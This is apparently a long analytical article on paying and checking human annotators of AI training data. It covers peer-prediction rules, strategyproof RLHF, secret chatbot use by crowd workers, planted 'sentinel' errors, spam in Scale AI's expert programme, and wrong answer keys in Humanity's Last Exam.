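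| Fixed pay, playing alone | $0.90 | not applicable | two-thirds of players honest throughout |

Under the first two rules, players found the well-paid equilibria without talking, and at most about 5% of games ended with everyone honest. The next two rules didn't lead to honesty either, which is more discouraging. They made identical claims unattractive, and few groups settled on making them, but many players seemed to experiment or answer at random instead. The fixed payment worked best, even though it gave nobody a financial reason to be honest.

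Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm when honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. Honesty took no effort in their game because each player could see the sweet. An annotator has to read two long responses first, and fixed pay doesn't reward that work. The instructions also made clear that false claims were acceptable, and the same small group played together for many rounds. A data company could change each annotator's partners and hide past labels. The experiment is good evidence that people will exploit a rule they understand, but it doesn't show how they behave when honest answers take work.

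In *The Effectiveness of Peer Prediction in Long-Term Forecasting*, Mandal, Radanović and Parkes (2020) studied a task that took effort. For a week, 891 Mechanical Turk workers forecast the answers to 18 questions, such as whether the price of Bitcoin would pass $6,500. One group earned money for accuracy once the answers were known. A second earned a daily payment based on correlated agreement with other forecasters, and a third received both payments. Workers in a fourth group were paid for accuracy and told each day how they ranked against their peers. The two groups with daily peer payments came back more often and updated their forecasts more.

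Their forecasts were no better. The four groups' average scores ranged from 0.717 to 0.726 and did not differ significantly. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.75. Most workers apparently knew too little for extra attention to help, like the workers in an earlier experiment who could not transcribe accented speech. Peer payments did increase effort here, which is what they are meant to do.

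Lehmann finds the evidence in the wider literature limited and generally weak, and he can't yet recommend these rules for science, policy or business. He mainly blames their complexity, because people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand. Many tests of the Bayesian truth serum never explained the rule and only told people that honest answers would earn the most. That announcement works fairly well by itself. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people asked a hypothetical question said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who also heard the announcement said 47%, close to the 44% that people gave when the donation was real. But the announcement is true only if everyone else is honest and the theory's assumptions hold, so Lehmann calls it potentially deceptive, and annotators who discovered this might stop trusting the developer.

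Some results are more encouraging. In a third experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people saw their truth-serum scores without any announcement and gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names. An earlier version of Lehmann's review describes two trials of a related rule, one with students grading each other and one with online workers, in which data quality rose slightly but significantly. It also describes an experiment in which Baillon, Peker and van der Zee fully explained the payments to participants, who could do an unpaid chore to get a clue about which of two boxes was correct. Participants with peer-based pay did the chore more often than those on flat pay, but less often than those paid for the correct answer. This experiment is probably the closest parallel to annotation, because people had to work for the information before they could report it.

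### Spot checks instead of peers

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown went further in a 2016 paper subtitled *Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse*, arguing that whenever people can coordinate on something easy to observe, peer prediction has an equilibrium in which nobody does the real work. They proposed checking a random fraction of reports against a trusted evaluator and paying a flat rate for the rest.

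Suppose a careful annotator matches the evaluator on 90% of pairs, and one who judges by length matches on 50%. If the developer checks 5% of the pairs and pays $5 for each match, the careful annotator earns an average of 0.05 × 0.4 × $5, or 10 cents, more per pair. This difference doesn't depend on what other annotators do. If the developer adds peer payments, the rewards from checks have to outweigh both the effort of reading and the extra money annotators can earn by all judging by length. For this reason, paying only for matches with the evaluator gave stronger guarantees with fewer checks than a large set of peer-prediction rules.

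Lehmann agrees that a developer who can verify answers should do so, and notes that even a small chance of verification preserves the incentive. But verification may be impossible. There is no correct answer to whether a poem is moving, and an evaluator who judges it just adds one more person's taste. Shnayder and colleagues also describe the experimental evidence on coordination as divided. They cite a study by Faltings and colleagues in which uninformative answers did not seem to be a problem, perhaps because a larger choice of answers made it harder for participants to settle on the same one. A developer can also remove some signals that take little effort to spot, for example by comparing only responses of similar length.

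For preference data, spot checks against an expert are safer than comparison with peers on questions of fact, because they can catch a mistake that all the annotators share. On questions of taste, both methods penalise annotators with unusual preferences.

### Annotators who want to change the chatbot

All these payment rules assume that annotators care about money and not about the effects of their labels. Shnayder and colleagues give the example of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to send it more customers. An annotator may likewise want a chatbot to be more cautious, or friendlier to a political cause. A bonus of a few cents is unlikely to outweigh a strong conviction.

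An annotator who cares how a model behaves can gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose five annotators rate how strict a chatbot should be about food safety, from 0 to 10, and their real opinions are 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the developer uses the average, honest answers give 5. The annotator who wants 7 can report 10 and raise the average to 5.6. With preference pairs, the same person could mark the stricter response as better every time, even when it seems too strict.

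If the developer uses the median, the exaggeration doesn't change the result, because the middle value of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 10 is still 5. Reporting a low number could only move the result the wrong way. Economists call a procedure strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues applied this idea to chatbots in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). They showed that existing RLHF methods are not strategyproof and that, in the worst case, a single strategic annotator can do unlimited damage to the result for the group. Their alternative estimates each annotator's preferences separately and takes the median of the estimates, with some caution where data are scarce. This method is approximately strategyproof and, with enough annotators and labels, approaches the best model for the group. But they also proved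 that with $k$ annotators, any completely strategyproof method can perform $k$ times worse than the best possible model in the worst case.

The method also needs many labels from each person. NVIDIA's annotators averaged only about 20 to 30 judgements each, which is very few for estimating one person's preferences across science, code and everyday advice. A developer who wanted this protection would probably have to hire fewer people for longer, which would give each of them more influence over the chatbot.

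## Annotators who can copy an AI's answer

Annotators who ask the same chatbot can all give the same answer without talking to each other. A developer that receives copied answers has paid human wages for labels it could have generated itself. The copies also contain the chatbot's mistakes, and a majority vote can't remove a mistake that most of the annotators copied.

In pre-annotation, the platform shows the annotator an AI's suggestion and pays them to check it. The developer knows what the AI suggested and can see whether the annotator changed it. When an annotator who is supposed to work alone secretly pastes the task into a chatbot, the developer sees only the finished label.

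### Secret use of chatbots

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made an early estimate of how often crowd workers use AI to write their answers. Around 1 June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar each to summarise the abstracts of medical papers. They trained a classifier to distinguish summaries people wrote before ChatGPT existed from summaries ChatGPT wrote, and in tests it was right at least 97% of the time. It classed 21 of the 46 new summaries as AI-written, or 15 under a stricter cut-off. Keystroke records showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five as human. But the sample was small, and summarising is tedious for people and easy for chatbots, so the rate for other work may have been lower.

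A month later, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task on Prolific (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). When they asked workers not to use a chatbot and showed the abstract as an image, which is harder to copy, estimated chatbot use fell from 28% to 16%. The AI-written summaries contained more of the abstracts' key terms than the human ones (40% against 31%) but were more similar to one another.

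Later researchers relied more on keystrokes. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed people on both sites about drones. They flagged people who copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something for every open question, or who admitted using AI. In *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, researchers flagged people who pasted text or pressed too few keys to have typed their answers, then checked each case by hand. A study covered in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* looked only for surveys that software had completed without a person.

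| Date | Where | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | summaries classed as AI-written | 33–46% |
| July 2023 | Prolific | summaries classed as AI-written | 33–35% |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | answers probably pasted from AI or another person | about 9% |
| July–August 2025 | Prolific | suspected chatbot users | 8% |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | suspected chatbot users | 84% |
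| Reported April 2026 | 12 survey companies | surveys completed by software | under 1% |
| Reported April 2026 | Mechanical Turk | surveys completed by software | about 16% |

The choice of site made a large difference in 2025 and 2026. However, Xu and Malkin's 8% is only four people out of 50. Organised groups may also account for part of the 84%, because 41% of their Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses. Prolific paid for the 2026 study and built its detector, and the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outside researchers can't test the detector. Each of these figures also covers a single task. According to Stanford's business school, nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used chatbots for some of their survey work.

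Identifying which workers used AI is harder than estimating how many did. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of the 44 treated unusually fast work as a sign. Yet Xu and Malkin's suspected chatbot users were, if anything, slower, taking a median of ten minutes compared with six for other participants.

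All these studies looked at written answers, whereas a preference label is a click. The rates of chatbot use they found may not apply to preference labels, because clicking at random is even quicker than asking a chatbot. In Xu and Malkin's study, 67% of suspected chatbot users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of everyone else, although all three chatbots the researchers tried got it right. Many of the suspected users had probably pasted in a chatbot's text for their written answers and then clicked carelessly.

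*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correlated-agreement rule from peer prediction to detect copying from clicks alone. The developer first has a chatbot label the same items, then applies the rule separately to each group of items that the chatbot gave the same label.

Suppose a chatbot calls 100 responses safe, but ten are dangerous. Two careful annotators who both flag those ten agree on every item. They would agree 82% of the time if their labels were compared across different items, so their score is the difference, 0.18. Two annotators who copy the chatbot agree 100% of the time in both comparisons, so they score zero. A pair with one copier and one careful annotator also scores zero.

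The researchers tested the method on two existing datasets with simulated cheaters. It worked best when the developer used the same chatbot as the annotators, and it may miss people who read each item before deciding whether to copy. It also gives nothing to a careful annotator who agrees with the chatbot on every item. As chatbots improve, there will be more such annotators, and labels alone can't distinguish them from people who copied.

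### When the platform shows the suggestion

AI suggestions can make labels more accurate. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI help made labelling faster and more accurate. An annotator who accepts every suggestion from an AI that is right 95% of the time will be more accurate than one who works alone and is right 80% of the time, but the remaining errors will be the AI's. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work which found that errors are more systematic when annotators start from suggestions and more random when they start from scratch.

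Beck and colleagues paid 2,784 people on Prolific to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in some of them.

| Planted error | Share of annotators who caught it |
|---|---|
| Misspelt or invented number | 82% |
| Number from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

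The annotators had the rules on screen, but applying them took some understanding of emissions accounting. One correct suggestion looked wrong to anyone who didn't know there are two ways to count emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of annotators accepted it. Hiring more people would not help with such items, because if three annotators each have an independent 31% chance of catching an error, a majority will catch it only 23% of the time.

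All the annotators earned £1.95, and half could win another 75p by finishing among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no clear difference, perhaps because they were already trying, thought the prize was out of reach, or found it too small. Annotators with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. Everyone saw AI suggestions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done better without them.

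Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, included a group that saw no AI suggestions. Their 410 annotators labelled the themes in quotations from community discussions, such as reasons for getting vaccinated. Without suggestions, the majority vote of five annotators matched 40% of GPT-4's labels. When annotators saw GPT-4's labels first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. These annotators felt more confident but were no faster, though part of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were.

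The themes have no answer key, so it is unclear whether the annotators learned from GPT-4 or merely followed it. Repeating the experiment with another model, Llama, suggests that they were at least partly following. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's scores were 0.44 and 0.79. But the two models scored only 0.62 against each other, so each group had moved towards the model whose suggestions it saw. A developer who tested a model against labels made with its suggestions would greatly overestimate how well it agrees with people.

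### Why a better AI makes checking less worthwhile

Checking an AI's suggestion benefits an annotator only when the AI is wrong. As the AI gets more reliable, it therefore costs more to keep people vigilant, which Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon (2025) call the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an employer may then reasonably choose to rely on the AI alone, or even prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

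Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, extend this result. In their simplest example, the AI is wrong with probability $p$, and an annotator who makes an effort of $e$, between 0 and 1, catches and corrects an error with probability $e$. The effort costs the annotator $e^2/2$, so each further bit of care is harder than the last. If every correct answer earns a reward $R$, the annotator can expect

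$$R\,(1-p+pe)-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

A little more effort raises the annotator's expected reward at the rate $Rp$ and their cost at the rate $e$, so they stop where the two are equal, at $e=Rp$. The table shows what is needed to keep effort at 0.5, a level that costs the annotator 0.125 per item.

| AI error rate (p) | Reward needed per correct answer | Average pay per item | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
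| 20% | 2.5 | 2.25 | 90% |
| 5% | 10 | 9.75 | 97.5% |
| 1% | 50 | 49.75 | 99.5% |

In the last row, the developer pays nearly all the money for answers that were correct before the annotator looked at them. The developer could recover it by charging annotators a fee or fining them for mistakes, but pay can't be negative in the model, and most employers would have to follow the same rule.

Yin and colleagues prove that more elaborate rules run into the same problem. Their theorem covers any payment that depends only on which answers are correct and never falls when another answer is correct. To keep effort above some minimum, the expected pay must be at least

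$$\mu^{-1}\!\left(C\log\frac1p\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the value that the annotator places on money, $\mu^{-1}$ converts that value back into money, and $C$ depends on the minimum effort. This grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, though slowly. For payments proportional to the number of correct answers, the minimum is $C/p$, which grows much faster.

The theorem covers bonuses for ordinary gold questions. If the AI is wrong on 1% of questions, and on the same share of gold questions, an annotator who accepts every suggestion will get all ten gold questions in a set of ten right 90% of the time.

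The proof assumes a single payment rule that has to work at every value of $p$. A developer who knows $p$ can do better. Suppose the AI is wrong 1% of the time, and the developer checks 100 answers, paying a bonus only if all of them are right. In the same model, a bonus of about 82 keeps effort at 0.5, at an average cost of about 0.50 per item instead of 49.75. But if the AI's error rate falls to 0.1%, this bonus produces an effort of less than 0.1, and the developer has to check about 1,000 answers instead of 100 to bring it back to 0.5. As the AI improves, either the pay or the number of checks must keep growing. The bonus also depends partly on luck. An annotator with an effort of 0.5 wins it 61% of the time, and one who checks nothing wins it 37% of the time.

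### Paying for errors that the developer planted

Yin and colleagues' solution is the sentinel task, an item on which the developer knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong, so an annotator who copies it always fails. Copying is usually enough to pass an ordinary gold question, because the AI's suggestion is usually right.

Suppose a share $\rho$ of the items are sentinels, and each one that the annotator corrects earns a bonus $b$. The annotator knows the share but not which items they are, and can expect

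$$\rho\,b\,e-\frac{e^2}{2}$$

The best effort is now $e=\rho b$, which doesn't depend on $p$. With a sentinel rate of 5% and a bonus of 10, effort is 0.5 whether the AI is wrong on a fifth of the ordinary items or on one in a thousand. The average bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per item.

Checking still finds fewer mistakes as the AI improves, so each prevented error costs more. When the AI's error rate is 20%, an effort of 0.5 prevents one error in every ten ordinary items, at a cost of about 2.50 in bonuses per prevented error. At 1%, it prevents one in every 200, and the cost per prevented error rises to about 50. Sentinels make careful checking affordable per item, but the developer still has to decide whether preventing an error is worth that much.

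A developer can make a sentinel by altering a correct suggestion, for instance by moving a box that the AI drew around an object in a photograph. The developer can also reuse a real mistake that an earlier annotator corrected. If the AI suggested that thawed chicken can never be refrozen and an annotator corrected this, the developer can show the same wrong suggestion to others. This second method only works for mistakes that someone noticed. If every earlier annotator believed the claim about chicken, nobody corrected it, so the developer can't reuse it as a sentinel.

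### Experiments without annotators

Yin and colleagues tested their method on two existing datasets, using simulated annotators rather than paid ones. They used a Pew Research Center survey from after the 2020 US election to estimate the share of people who approved of each candidate's messages. They used the other dataset to estimate how phosphorylation, a chemical change in proteins, is related to protein regions without a fixed structure. In both cases, a model predicted the missing labels, and a simulated annotator corrected its errors with a probability equal to the effort the formula predicted.

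The method combined sentinels with a rule for choosing which items to send for labelling. For the same precision, it cost about 80% less than the alternatives on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins. These savings show that the statistics work if annotators behave as the model assumes, but they are not evidence that real annotators do. The survey would also be a strange task for a real annotator, because careful reading would not reveal whether a stranger approved of a speech.

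Beck and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that annotators adjust their effort to the AI's error rate. The first three suggestions were all wrong for half of the annotators and all right for the other half. The first group should then have checked the later suggestions more closely, but the two groups did about equally well. Three items may be too few to change annotators' minds about the AI, and the researchers didn't pay them for each correct answer.

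### Objections to sentinels

Annotators who can recognise sentinels will check only those. Yin and colleagues argue that sentinels reuse real AI mistakes, so an annotator has to check the answer to know that it is wrong. Partial recognition only weakens the incentive. If annotators think an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being a sentinel instead of 5%, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. In a simulation with this degree of suspicion, the method still did better than the alternatives. The argument doesn't cover annotators who share lists of test items, as some can already do with gold questions.

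Planted errors may also differ from the ones the AI makes on its own. Yin and colleagues consider this less serious when finding a mistake takes much more work than fixing it, as in proofreading, because even an artificial error makes the annotator read the text. For numbers, they advise planting an error large enough to matter but too small to notice at a glance. But Beck and colleagues' annotators caught 82% of misspelt numbers and only 31% of the errors that broke the rules in the same tables. Annotators who earn bonuses for finding wrong digits may therefore get better at that while still missing other kinds of error.

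Sentinels also require the developer to show people suggestions that it knows are false. In the model, annotators know the sentinel rate and the bonus, so the developer deceives them only about individual items. Yin and colleagues call for fair wages, transparent policies and respect for annotators' autonomy. A developer could go further and reveal the sentinels after each batch, so that annotators aren't left believing false claims about medicine or food safety. It would then need new sentinels for later batches.

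The calculations assume that the developer knows how much annotators dislike effort and how much they value money. Yin and colleagues suggest estimating both from pilot studies and past work. They also simulated annotators who valued money at only 25–75% of what the developer assumed. Effort fell in the same proportion, but their method still gave more precise estimates than the alternatives. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines workers who misjudge how capable an AI is and choose their effort accordingly. This mistake matters less with a sentinel bonus, because the best level of effort then depends on how common annotators think the sentinels are, not on how often they think the AI fails.

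The model also leaves out annotators who change a correct suggestion to a wrong one. Beck and colleagues' annotators did this, and those who spent longer on the task did it more often. When the AI is right 99% of the time, correcting half of its errors removes 0.5 wrong labels per 100. If the same annotators wrongly change 1% of the correct suggestions, they add 0.99, so the developer pays for labels that are less accurate than the AI's own. Counting these changes against the bonus would discourage them, but the developer would need some items where it knows the suggestion is right.

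Sentinels are harder to use against secret copying, because the developer doesn't control the answers an annotator's chatbot gives. Yin and colleagues suggest adding items that AI models are known to get wrong, but admit that this can distort the mix of items in the data. Such items also stop working once a new model can answer them correctly. Even when the platform shows its own suggestions, an annotator can paste one into another chatbot and ask whether it is right. That chatbot may well spot an altered number, and the annotator would then earn the bonus without reading anything.

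A sentinel also works only if its suggestion is definitely wrong. When careful people disagree about which of two responses is better, the developer has no such suggestion to plant. An annotator who accepts the AI's choice may be copying it or may agree with it.

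## Quality failures in two expert projects: Scale AI's work for Google and Humanity's Last Exam

The data company Scale AI supplied training data for Google's chatbot through a programme called "Bulba Experts". One problem was that some of the text had been secretly copied from chatbots. In June 2025 the business magazine Inc. reported on internal Scale documents about the programme, covering March 2023 to April 2024. Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 difficult questions for AI models, had many wrong official answers, even though most of its contributors were researchers, professors or people with graduate degrees who had good reasons to write excellent questions.

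### Spam in the Bulba Experts programme

Google's work called for experts in the relevant fields, but contributors flooded the programme with spam, described in the documents as "writing gibberish, writing incorrect information, GPT-generated thought processes". Frank Landymore gives these details in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, a summary of Inc.'s report. Any reviewer can spot gibberish, but only an expert can recognise incorrect information, and reasoning copied from a chatbot may even be correct.

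A former manager who had reviewed work on Remotasks, one of Scale's platforms, said that clients required certain degrees but nobody checked whether contributors had them. The manager recalled that the team that assigned contributors once sent over 800 spammers, who spammed every task, and that there were too few reviewers to track them down.

Many spammers were paid anyway. "People made so much money," a former contributor told Inc., although Landymore describes Scale's workforce as badly underpaid. Both can be true when pay is per task. If a task pays $5 and takes half an hour to do properly, a careful contributor earns $10 an hour. A spammer who submits a task every two minutes and gets paid for half of them earns $75 an hour. Doubling the rate would add $10 to the careful contributor's hourly pay and $75 to the spammer's, so higher pay alone would probably have attracted more spam.

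Scale's controls were crude. In memos, it told staff to reject or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela. This shut out honest people there, but some of the spammers Scale had caught came back by using a VPN, which hides a user's location. Scale also advised supervisors to run submissions through ZeroGPT, a tool that tries to detect AI-written text.

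When most submissions are written by humans, even a fairly good AI detector wrongly flags many of them. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 submissions are AI-written, and a detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It flags 900 AI-written submissions and 450 human ones, so a third of its flags are wrong. Scale's quality control also wrongly penalized people. Business Insider found a list of nearly 1,000 contractors whom the company had "mistakenly banned". The list doesn't give an error rate, which would also depend on how many people Scale banned correctly, but each mistaken ban took away someone's work and may have deprived Scale of a good annotator.

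A Scale spokesperson said Inc.'s story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The former contractors' accounts could still be true, because Scale could have paid for bad work and discarded it later. No public figure shows how much spam was left in the data delivered to Google, and Google may have filtered the data itself before training its models. Landymore wonders whether the spam could explain the errors in AI Overviews, Google's AI-written search summaries, but there is no evidence that it affected any model.

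Scale could have reduced most of these failures by paying to check degrees and review work. Hidden gold questions would have caught the gibberish. They would have been less effective at catching wrong answers given confidently by qualified people, which were the main problem in Humanity's Last Exam.

### Prizes for questions that models failed

Scale created Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, because leading models had nearly perfect scores on older tests. The exam is meant for testing models, not training them, so its errors distort their scores but don't affect what they learn. Developers who write hard problems for training face the same difficulties, and in training a wrong answer key also rewards models for wrong answers.

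Humanity's Last Exam had a $500,000 prize pool. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Submit Your Toughest Questions for Humanity's Last Exam*. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the resulting paper, and people with more accepted questions were listed higher. Under the guidelines, answers had to be unambiguous, acceptable to other experts, and independent of personal taste. Nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions contributed.

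The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam first tested each question on several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A question with a single exact answer passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed only if the models did no better than chance. Their paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reports that contributors made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed.

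Human reviewers then scored the surviving questions against a rubric and suggested improvements, and the organisers and further experts chose the final questions. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the reviewers came from Outlier, one of the platforms that had supplied contributors to Bulba Experts, but this time all of them had a graduate degree in their field. However, they did not have to verify a solution in full if doing so would take more than five minutes, even though the questions were written to be among the hardest in their subjects.

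After the exam's first release, the organisers offered rewards for reports of serious errors until 21 March 2025. Paying for error reports is sensible because it rewards checking that the first reviewers had no time to do. But the terms, which Scale AI published, promised no specific sum, let the organisers decide what counted as an error, and disqualified anyone who posted an error publicly. The organisers removed every error they confirmed, replaced some questions from a backup pool, and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April.

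### How many answers were wrong

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse used its own AI research assistant and independent experts to compare the official answers with published research. Published work directly contradicted about 29% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, adds that the literature supported about half and that the remaining fifth depended on interpretation. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

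The organisers replied with their own review of the biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25% if a single expert's disagreement was enough to count. For the exam as a whole, Phan and colleagues estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%. They also promised a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling.

Part of the gap between 29% and 18% comes from the standard used to judge the answers. An answer that rests on a contributor's unpublished laboratory experience may be right even if the literature contradicts it, and published papers can be wrong. In *Some Notes on Humanity's Last Exam*, the contributor sweenesm describes choosing a topic on which researchers had published false ideas that others later corrected, in the hope that models would repeat the mistake. That question did not make the final exam, but others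 like it may have. An auditor who found only the older papers would mark a correct answer as wrong. But experts can share a mistaken belief, so their agreement doesn't prove that an answer key is right. Even the organisers' lower figure means that nearly one in five answers in these subjects was open to serious doubt.

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later project by the Chinese technology company Alibaba, checked all 2,500 questions, including those in the other subjects. Domain experts reviewed each question, several AI models tried to solve it, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions as they stood, corrected 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some of the corrected questions had faults only in the written explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score.

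One of the corrected questions concerned speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each word. The question was how often the second model would accept a word if both were the same model. The official answer was less than 100% of the time, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently in the two roles. The correct theoretical answer is 100%, so a model that reasoned correctly would have been marked wrong. The contributor clearly knew a good deal about the hardware but confused a practical detail with a property of the method.

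On text questions where the wording or the answer had changed, the corrections raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 14% to 52%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from 20% to 50%. Over all the text questions, GPT-5.2 gained about 10 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6 about 8, which implies that the wording or the answer changed in roughly a quarter of them.

The method probably explains some of the improvement. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between the models and the answer key as one sign of an error, and models could also propose corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but this procedure is best at finding errors that lowered the models' scores. It is likely to miss a wrong answer in the key if the models gave the same answer.

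Many of the remaining doubts may be impossible to settle cheaply. Among the questions that failed the first check, about 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were definitely wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, most answers were uncertain because the question left out an assumption or the available experts could not decide.

Researchers were still finding errors in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions that needed several steps of reasoning. The official answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible. The table compares the estimates.

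| Who checked | Questions | What counted against an answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | chemistry and biology, text only | published research contradicts it | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | experts disagree with it | about 18% |
| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | at least one expert disagrees with it | 25% |
| Phan and colleagues | whole exam | experts disagree with it | 15.4% |
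| Zhai and colleagues | text questions | they corrected the question or answer | roughly 25% |
| *The Answer Is Not the Argument* | 99 physics questions | incorrect or physically impossible | 16% |

### Why a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

The organisers kept only questions on which models' answers differed from the official answer, which can happen because the question is hard or because the official answer is wrong. This filter removes many sound questions but almost none with wrong official answers, so it raised the share of errors even though the contributors were not unusually careless.

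Suppose contributors submit 10,000 questions, of which 9,500 are sound and 500 (5%) have a wrong answer key. If no model ever gives the same wrong answer as the key, all 500 bad questions pass the filter. The number of sound questions that pass depends on how good the models are.

| Sound questions that at least one model answers correctly | Sound questions left | Questions with wrong keys left | Share with wrong keys |
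|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| 50% | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 80% | 1,900 | 500 | 21% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 51% |

If $w$ is the share of submissions with wrong keys and $a$ is the share of sound questions that at least one model answers correctly, the share of wrong keys after filtering is

$$\frac{w}{w+(1-w)(1-a)}$$

The last row of the table shows that with better models, more than half of the finished test is wrong, even though the contributors make the same number of mistakes as before.

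In Humanity's Last Exam, about 19% of attempts passed the filter. If every question with a wrong answer key was among them, the filter made wrong keys about five times as common. An error rate of 3% among the submissions would then have become 16%, and 5% would have become 27%, which is about the range the audits found. This calculation is rough, because some of the 70,000 attempts were probably new versions of the same question, models sometimes share a contributor's mistake, and the reviewers must have caught some errors afterwards. Still, it shows that a low error rate among contributors would be enough to explain the results.

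The filter also gave contributors misleading feedback. Models would often solve a sound question, forcing its writer to try again, but if the writer had made a mistake in the solution, every model would fail and the question would look like a success. The prizes gave people a reason to keep trying until the models failed, and an honest contributor couldn't easily tell whether they had failed because the question was hard or because its answer was wrong.

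A second filter probably had a similar effect. In April 2025 the organisers looked for questions that models could answer only with a web search, and removed those whose answers were easy to find. A correct answer that appears in published research is easier to find than an incorrect one, so removing searchable questions tends to raise the share of remaining answers that the literature contradicts. FutureHouse measured that share three months later.

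In an older test, wrong answer keys were heavily concentrated among the questions that models failed. Liang Yue and Eric Vance gave 12 models from three companies 5,406 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test that leading models had largely mastered. They examined 69 disputed questions and found that 63 had a wrong key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). Those 63 were only about 1% of all the questions but 91% of the disputed ones, so a test made up of just the disputed questions would be almost worthless.

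*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used a statistical method to flag labels that looked wrong in tests of AI models. In RM-Bench, a test for reward models, it flagged 12% of the difficult programming items and 2% of the easy mathematics ones. This is weaker evidence, because the two groups differ in subject as well as difficulty, and a flagged label may be correct.

Developers can still use a difficulty filter if they check the answers properly. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test, started with 68,214 exam questions, removed every question that any of four models answered correctly, and kept 3,466. Its answers were established separately, from the original exams and through human checks. The filter was so severe that these checks had to be very good. If only 0.5% of the original answers had been wrong and all of those questions had survived, about 10% of the final test would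 have had wrong answers. Checking again after filtering is therefore safer, and it is also cheaper because far fewer questions are left.

The same selection effect makes errors easier to find. A reviewer with limited time should start with the questions where several good models agree on an answer that differs from the key. In the MMLU study, the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases. But somebody still has to work out the answer independently, since changing a key just because models disagree with it would put the models' mistakes into the test.

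### The expert market in 2026

Checking difficult answers has become expensive, with some lawyers earning $400 an hour. At an assumed rate of $100 an hour, a two-hour review of each of the 13,000 questions that passed the exam's difficulty filter would have cost $2.6 million. Reviewing only the final 2,500 this way would have cost $500,000, as much as the prize pool. A developer with a fixed budget may get more accurate answers by buying fewer questions and paying for longer reviews.

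Much expert work now consists of writing rubrics. These can have the same selection problem if a developer favours prompts on which models score badly, because a model will also score badly when a criterion is wrong. A second expert can check a mathematical answer by solving the problem, but two experts may reasonably disagree about what a good legal memo must contain.

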